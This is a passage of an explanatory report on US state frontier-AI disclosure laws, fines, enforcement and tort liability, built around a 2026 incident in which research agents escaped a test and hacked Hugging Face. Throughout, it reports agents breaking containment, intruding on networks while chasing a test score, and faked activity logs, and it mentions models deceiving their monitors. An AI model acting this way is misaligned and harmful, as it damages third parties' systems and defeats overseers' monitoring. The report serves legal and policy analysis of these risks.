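A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years.

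### The safety framework

The California Legislature's text requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

The developer must also follow its framework, which makes the document useful after an incident. If the developer commits in the framework to stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet, and the logs show that a test continued for a week afterward, the developer has violated the law even if it reported the incident on time.

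A vague framework is much harder to violate, because a promise of "appropriate monitoring" gives an investigator almost nothing to compare with the developer's logs. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York officials could use that wording to reject a framework that offers only generalities.

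The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University in New York, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will review the frameworks with DIGIT and independently evaluate advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 does not assign any office to review the frameworks, so a weak one may go unchallenged there until something goes wrong.

### The transparency report

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

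If the developer had reported in its summary that its model could not break into a well-defended network, and an agent using the model then did so, officials would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. The tests might have been poor, or the developer might have misreported them.

The duty to publish begins only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it would not have had to publish a transparency report for it.

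### Summaries of internal risk

For an unreleased model, the main standing disclosure is the confidential summary of risk from internal use. A large developer in California can choose a reasonable schedule instead of filing every three months, while in New York the office must agree to any alternative. National Law Review reports that current New York guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The summary for the quarter of the 1 March 2027 break-in would be due by 30 April.

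The laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that had assessed nothing would seem to have nothing to send. But the developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. A series of empty summaries would therefore be a reason to check whether it was doing so.

New York's office may pass these summaries to other government bodies. SB 53's equivalent provision covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention the summaries. That could make it harder for Cal OES to share them with another agency investigating the same developer.

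### Registration

A large developer that registers in New York must pay a share of what the state spends on administering the law and give its business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. DIGIT then knows which companies to question if a victim reports an attack by an unidentified agent. The register does not list everyone who must report incidents, because smaller frontier developers must report them but do not have to register.

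New York can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information, or $365,000 over a year. Illinois sets the same daily amount. The Paypers reports that a New York spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that did not register.

### What the public learns about an incident

Almost nothing in an individual incident report has to become public. Anonymised annual summaries begin in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. All three states must leave out of these summaries any information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

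There are so few large developers that it may be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved. If Cal OES received one report in a year, readers might identify the company from almost any detail. A total of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that developers had failed to report some. Cal OES has already concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, so the best-known incident of 2026 may not appear in California's first total.

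New York's annual report can cover more. It must include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. The office could therefore discuss incidents that fell outside the definition. WRFA, a radio station in western New York, describes the report as public.

#### Confidentiality against publication

California's legislature justified secrecy in SB 53 by finding that incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". A developer may also write more candidly if its competitors will not read the report.

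The same legislature found that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI, and called sharing information with the public a key way to increase transparency. Outside researchers can notice errors that a small state office misses. Publication would also let customers and the developer's own staff compare the official account with what they know. In the Hugging Face case, for example, METR's investigators found faked activity logs. A one-page report that stayed with Cal OES would not have let outsiders look for such problems.

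The exemption from public-records requests covers the entire incident report and never expires, although secrecy makes most sense for technical details. Readers can see that something is missing when a developer redacts its framework, but they may never learn that an incident report exists.

A better rule would require the developer to publish a short notice soon after an incident and a fuller account once it has fixed the flaw. New York's office may be able to require this, because its rule-making power covers publication requirements for information produced after an incident. California's exemption restricts public access to the state's copy but does not prevent a developer from publishing the same facts itself.

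### False statements and the good-faith exception

In all three states, frontier developers may not make statements that are false or misleading in a material way about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

The prohibition does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer ran careful tests, found no sign that a model could evade monitoring and said so, a later escape would not make the statement a violation. If it had run no relevant tests, good faith alone would not be enough.

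The case is harder when the speaker is honest but a colleague knows the statement is false. Suppose an engineer sees agents reach the internet in May, and in June a spokesperson who is unaware of this announces that every test remained contained. The spokesperson acted in good faith, but whether the statement was reasonable probably depends on how hard the company tried to find out what had happened, and SB 53 sets no standard for that effort.

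California added the exception late, and a State Assembly analysis lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill. It protects researchers who make honest mistakes about a poorly understood technology, but it also gives a company's lawyers an argument in almost every case.

The prohibition on false statements covers a narrow range of subjects. A false claim that an agent took no customer data might violate it only if the claim also concerned catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its framework. Silence is not a false statement, so the state can punish it only if another provision required the developer to report or publish.

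### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the first person outside management to notice that a report is false or missing. SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

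The second ground matters because a dangerous event may not break any rule. A safety researcher who had good reason to see such a danger in an agent's escape could report the escape even if the developer had no duty to. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law, and so would need to identify one.

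Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and give each person who uses it a monthly update. Every quarter, they must share the disclosures and their responses with officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a disclosure does not receive that disclosure.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that covered employees can sue over retaliation, although only the Attorney General can enforce the law's main disclosure duties. An employee must show that protected activity contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because the employer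 usually holds the records that explain its decision.

Illinois protects the same group and lets them report to its emergency management agency as well. But the Illinois act creates no private right of action for violations, so an employee who wanted to sue would probably need to use the state's separate Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

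### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

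The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that too, so they might have to rely on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

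The audit covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor checking whether staff had followed it could easily find one that was never reported to the state. The legislature could make such discoveries more reliable by adding incident reporting to the audit.

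### The maximum fines

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois both set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

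The state penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a single California violation cannot exceed 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. For a much larger company, the share is tiny. The table compares the fines for a company just above the threshold with those for a hypothetical company with revenue of 20 billion (dollars for the state fines, euros for the EU fine).

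| Maximum fine | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.015%) |
| European Union | €15 million (3%) | €600 million (3%) |

The larger company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of its revenue.

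One incident can produce several violations. A developer that failed to report an incident, made a false statement about it and broke its own framework could face up to $3 million in penalties in California. In New York the total could reach $7 million if a court treated the second and third as subsequent violations. Neither state's statute specifies whether each additional day of silence counts as a new violation, although New York sets a daily penalty for failing to register.

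Illinois and New York, like California, leave the main penalties to their Attorneys General, but DIGIT and the Illinois agency can impose the daily registration penalties after a hearing. If an Attorney General decides not to pursue a false or missing incident report, neither a victim nor a competitor can seek the penalty instead, though claims for compensation are separate.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

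The largest state case so far appears to rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office calls this a public nuisance and a violation of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes accusations of deceptive safety claims. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

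SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. Cal OES had already said the attack was not reportable, so a claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report it would have contradicted another state office. SB 53's ban on false statements was still available, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and framework compliance. A general law against unfair or fraudulent practices has neither limit and can also cover how OpenAI ran the test.

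The lawsuit followed a formal investigation. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems. A subpoena compels a company to produce information, a power that SB 53 does not give Cal OES when a report looks incomplete.

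Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from frontier-model work unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would constrain the company far more than a $1 million fine. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) finds that state attorneys general have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws in AI cases, including those over agents' intrusions. If the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the industry led to a case about misleading safety claims, that case would rest on similar law.

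On 17 November, New York Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the state's disclosure law, the RAISE Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in her office. It was still hiring lawyers in late November. The unit cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January, but it can already use New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security and notice of data breaches.

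In August 2026, the European Commission made formal information requests under the AI Act itself, and no fine appears to have followed. There also appears to have been no fine under SB 53. Legal 500's review of state enforcement, published on 27 November, mentions lawsuits against AI companies but no penalty under a frontier disclosure law.

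## When a developer must pay for harm

Penalties under the disclosure laws go to the state, so a business whose servers an AI agent has wrecked must seek compensation under tort law, the rules on when one person must pay for injuring another. Judges made most of those rules long before AI agents existed.

Suppose that in spring 2027 a frontier developer hires a contractor to test how well an unreleased model can hack. The contractor leaves the test environment connected to the internet. An agent running on the model gets into the network of a small bookkeeping firm in Fresno, California, deletes customer records and corrupts the built-in software of four servers, which will no longer start. The firm spends $60,000 on new servers and $50,000 on rebuilding the records, and loses $40,000 in profit while it is closed. One of its customers, a bakery, cannot run its payroll and loses $15,000. Nobody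 is injured, so SB 53 probably requires no report.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

Duty is the easy element to establish in a negligence claim against a developer. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, whether or not they had a contract with the victim. A company that lets an agent practise hacking can foresee damage to other people's computers, and after the summer of 2026 no frontier developer could plausibly deny that this damage is foreseeable.

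Breach depends on what a careful developer would have done, and there is little settled practice to compare with. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, judged that Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had acted unreasonably in relaxing its models' safeguards. He doubted it would succeed, because testing a less restricted model has real benefits. But he wrote within days of OpenAI's first account, a month before OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings in its technical report. The claim looks considerably stronger given those warnings and the decision to restart the tests days after the July outage.

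The Fresno firm could simply point to the open internet connection as evidence of carelessness. If the developer's safety framework promised to check the isolation of every hacking test and nobody checked this one, the firm could also cite the broken promise, though that evidence would not be conclusive. After the federal warning about agents and misconfigurations, the developer would find it hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

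#### Proving what the model did

Causation may be harder for the bookkeeping firm to prove, because at first it sees only an intruder connecting from a rented cloud server. Weil notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them, and a bookkeeping firm has far less expertise. The firm could sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the hosting company. But if the developer deletes its logs after 90 days, the best evidence may disappear before the firm knows whose logs to ask for. Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence when it could foresee a lawsuit, but this is little help against a developer that never noticed the intrusion.

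If the logs survive, the firm can succeed by showing that a closed connection would have kept the agent in. It does not have to explain why the model behaved as it did, because negligence concerns the choices people made. A claim that blamed the model's training would be much harder to prove, since experts would have to show that different training would probably have prevented the attack. Weil points out that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it has the goals they intended.

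#### Which losses count

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in negligence in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Four ruined servers | $60,000 | Yes, as property damage |
| Deleted records | $50,000 | Uncertain; courts disagree about whether corrupted data is physical damage |
| The firm's lost profit | $40,000 | Probably, as far as it follows from the damaged servers |
| The bakery's loss | $15,000 | Probably not |

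A business that loses money without suffering injury or property damage has what lawyers call pure economic loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover for the customers they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The court saw no sensible way to limit such claims. An AI agent that disabled a payment service could cause mostly this kind of loss, spread over thousands of shops, and negligence law might leave the shops to bear nearly all of it.

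The firm could also try to recover for the deleted records under California's computer-crime statute, which lets a computer's owner sue an intruder for damage or loss, including the cost of finding out what the intruder altered. But the defendant must have acted knowingly, and the developer would argue that it didn't know its agent had left the test.

#### Several companies

The developer would also blame its contractor. A company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor.

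If the developer and the contractor were both careless, California law lets the firm collect its financial loss, minus its own share of the fault, from either. Suppose a court accepts all $150,000 of the firm's losses and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the contractor and 20% to the firm, which had left an old password active. The firm can collect $120,000 from the developer, which must then pursue the contractor for its $45,000 share. This matters because a small testing company may be unable to pay.

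### Can the developer blame the agent?

Under vicarious liability, if one of the developer's employees had hacked the firm to do well on an assigned task, the developer would owe whatever the employee owed, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. Weil explains that this rule does not extend to AI agents, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own. The agent therefore commits no legal wrong for which the developer could be vicariously liable.

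Even if the law treated agents like employees, victims would oddly have a weaker claim when the failure was more alarming. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably have been liable for the July intrusion, since the agents were pursuing the test score that OpenAI had told them to pursue. But if a model attacked a company in pursuit of a goal it had picked up by accident in training, it would be acting outside its job, and the developer would probably not be liable.

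Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The developer can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The section creates no new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove carelessness. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice.

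Federal officials have described broader liability for developers than the law provides. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and that his vice chair, Scott Kupor, cited existing product-liability law as a way to hold developers accountable. Neither statement changes what a claimant must prove. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Justice Department could also prosecute a company on the theory that it recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system's misconduct. The department would have to prove that state of mind, and the bookkeeping firm could not use a prosecution to obtain its $150,000.

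### Strict product liability and the chatbot cases

Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The firm would still have to prove that it suffered damage and that a defect in the product caused that damage. A defect can be a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. In an AI agent, a dangerous design is the most likely of the three.

Under California law, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This would help the bookkeeping firm a great deal, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

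The claim would probably fail before reaching that point, because strict liability applies to companies that put products on the market, and this developer was testing a model it had never released. Most of the known incidents of 2026 also arose in testing or other internal work. If the agent had been part of a coding assistant sold to the public, the firm could have sued as a bystander, which California courts have allowed since 1969.

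Courts have also hesitated to call software a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered the case of readers who became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for them. AI companies make a related argument about chatbot output.

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the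 parents of a California teenager who died by suicide claim both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

A hacking agent is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is. Commands that corrupt a server express no ideas, so the free-speech argument is weak. The greater obstacle for the Fresno firm is still that the model had not been released.

### Near misses and absent claimants

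Developers do not have to pay for near misses, so if the agent had found the firm's login page and stopped there, the developer would owe nothing, even though it had run the test just as badly.

Liability also requires somebody willing to sue. Hugging Face had losses and an unusually good opportunity to sue. As Weil observes, the developer had identified itself, had described its decision to weaken the safeguards and could afford to pay. By early October Hugging Face had not sued. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), attributed this to "structural reasons", which he did not specify in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes. A company in that position might depend on the developer as a customer or supplier. The bookkeeping firm has reason to hesitate because fees for lawyers and forensic experts could consume much of a $150,000 claim.

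Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the injured firm sue over an unfiled report, but both leave ordinary tort claims in place. According to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk, the RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, so the dispute about the contractor would be much the same in New York.

A breach of SB 53 might still indirectly help the firm's claim. If the developer had illegally concealed an earlier escape through the same flaw, the firm could argue that managers knew of the danger and did nothing. California courts can also presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The developer would answer that SB 53 is meant to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and a court might well agree.

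### The lawsuits of 2026

On 29 September 2026, LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that the company broke California's computer-crime statute. The complaint attributes knowledge to people as well as agents, alleging that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In support, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber guardrails and to set agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

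LASST does not own the servers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property. It says it lost dozens of hours of staff time, diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is asking for an injunction forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, so Hugging Face would receive no compensation even if LASST won.

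Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including one involving the Australian health database and an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library. The plaintiffs want to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. This would require a court to decide how dangerous future models will be, which is very different from deciding who caused past damage. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control" their systems. If a court accepted that as fact, future claimants could prove much more easily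 that the harm was foreseeable.

Besides California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The states want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. The Florida Attorney General's complaint brings claims under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law.

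British Columbia's lawsuit could make a developer's failure to warn a ground for compensation. According to Bot Mutiny, the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. California has recognised a comparable duty for psychotherapists since 1976, when its Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient threatens. Extending that duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users would be a large step, and the therapist cases depend on a close relationship with the patient. No court had ruled on the province's claim when Bot Mutiny was published.

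### The European Union's new product rules

American judges are still working through whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the previous rules.

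The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts can consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release.

A bookkeeping firm in Lyon with the same losses as the one in Fresno could not claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A developer that never placed the model on the market also has a defence. The firm would have to rely on French law on fault, which the directive does not affect.

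If an agent in a commercial photo-editing program wipes a freelance photographer's computer, which also holds family pictures, the photographer can claim for the computer, because it was partly for private use, and for the family pictures, but not for data used for work.

If the photographer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If a defect is proven and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

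A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The photographer therefore has to show that the agent probably wiped the machine, and the company must then produce evidence that the agent did not.

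Several companies can be liable together, including the maker of a defective component, so the developer of the underlying model may have to pay alongside the company that sold the editing program. But unless national law removes it, the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will surely try to use it. The test is whether the best knowledge available anywhere would have revealed the defect, so a company could not defend itself by saying it had not read published research about agents escaping from tests.

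#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped the firm in Lyon more. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law, which businesses can bring as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

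The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Some member states and companies had questioned whether the EU needed another liability law on top of the AI Act and the product directive. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the decision. Businesses harmed by AI agents now depend on 27 national systems of fault liability, which have different rules on economic loss and obtaining evidence.

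### Proposals in the United States

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required by statute that developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. When a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how it compared with other companies' protocols. Negligence claimants now have to raise these issues without a statute to cite.

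Newsom's veto message did not single out these provisions. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

As originally introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have reduced developers' liability. A private body designated by the Attorney General could have certified a model's safety, and the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Whether an injured person could recover damages would have depended on the quality of the certifying body.

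Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, so courts would no longer have to decide case by case whether a chatbot is one. Injured individuals and attorneys general could sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty.

After the summer of 2026, lawmakers focused on agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would create claims against the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators of both parties wanted criminal as well as civil liability, and wanted it to cover users too.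 Some executives also support civil liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, included liability rules and mandatory incident reporting in a policy roadmap.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could send in government auditors to test the products. Neither report mentions compensation for victims.

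Tort law is mostly state law, so the measure's override of state AI laws might also displace some negligence claims, depending on its wording. Victims would then lose a remedy in exchange for a duty that only the government could enforce.

Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, suggesting he would not sign new rules. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they will still struggle to enact them. Any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

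### The argument over stricter liability

Weil wants developers to pay for harm even when they have been careful. Tort law already imposes strict liability on a few activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, and he argues that frontier AI development belongs among them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had trained its models against such conduct and restricted their network access, but the agents still got out.

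The later evidence weakens that example. Ordinary care might have prevented the attack, and a danger that ordinary care can remove does not belong in the category. The argument better fits a developer that follows every known precaution and still loses control. Courts also reserve the category for activities that are not in common use, a condition that will be harder to meet as thousands of companies begin to run agents.

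Bills in Rhode Island and New York would follow a narrower version of Weil's principle. If an AI system does something that would be a tort for a human, the developer would pay however careful it had been, unless a user, or an intermediary who adapted the model, intended the conduct or was negligent. This exception spares developers from paying for every misuse by a customer. But in the Fresno case the contractor was negligent. If it counts as a user or such an intermediary, the developer would not be strictly liable, and its liability would again depend on fault.

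#### Damages for the disaster that did not happen

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has. A company facing a $1 trillion judgment would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, so the rest gives it no additional reason to be careful. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's framework would first require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The requirement would apply once a company uses a model internally, and perhaps sooner.

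Some risks are also too large for insurers. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), a complaint by nonprofits cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reportedly warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

For these risks, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer would pay for the uninsurable risk it took whenever the same conduct caused a smaller harm that it could afford to compensate. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls such events "nearly catastrophic".

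If the probabilities are known, a court can set punitive damages so that a developer faces the full expected cost of a catastrophe while it can still pay. Suppose a way of testing agents carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $100 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident like the one in Fresno. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

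Critics doubt that any court could estimate the probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, the correct award falls from $1 billion to $10 million, and serious researchers' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For the firm's $150,000 in compensation, that ratio would allow $1.35 million, while $1 billion is more than 6,600 times that amount. California law also requires that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful developer could not owe punitive damages. A judge could not adopt Weil's proposal without a substantial change in the law.

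The economist Robin Hanson suggested a cruder formula in 2023. Damages would equal (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm, M is a minimum sum, F is a multiplier above one, and N is how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or theft by the AI, contributed to the harm. With a minimum of $50,000, a multiplier of 2 and three warning signs, the firm's $150,000 loss would produce damages of $1.6 million. A court would only need to establish what happened in the incident. However, the multiplier is arbitrary, and nothing ties the total to the actual risk.

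Another objection is that liability could push developers to eliminate small accidents without doing much about catastrophes. Weil concedes this in the discussion beneath *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his article. For instance, a developer might block its agents from outside websites but do nothing about their readiness to deceive the people monitoring them. Weil proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a small accident would attract heavy damages only if preventing it would also tend to prevent the catastrophe. This is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate that correlation as well.

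Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law cannot deal adequately with very large harms. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that this is true of current tort law but that his proposed changes would fix it. In a separate post for the institute, he accepts that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, because no case would arise in which to award the damages. He also accepts that one laboratory cannot sensibly be held liable for provoking its rivals into moving faster and taking less care.

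## How each rule changes precautions and testing

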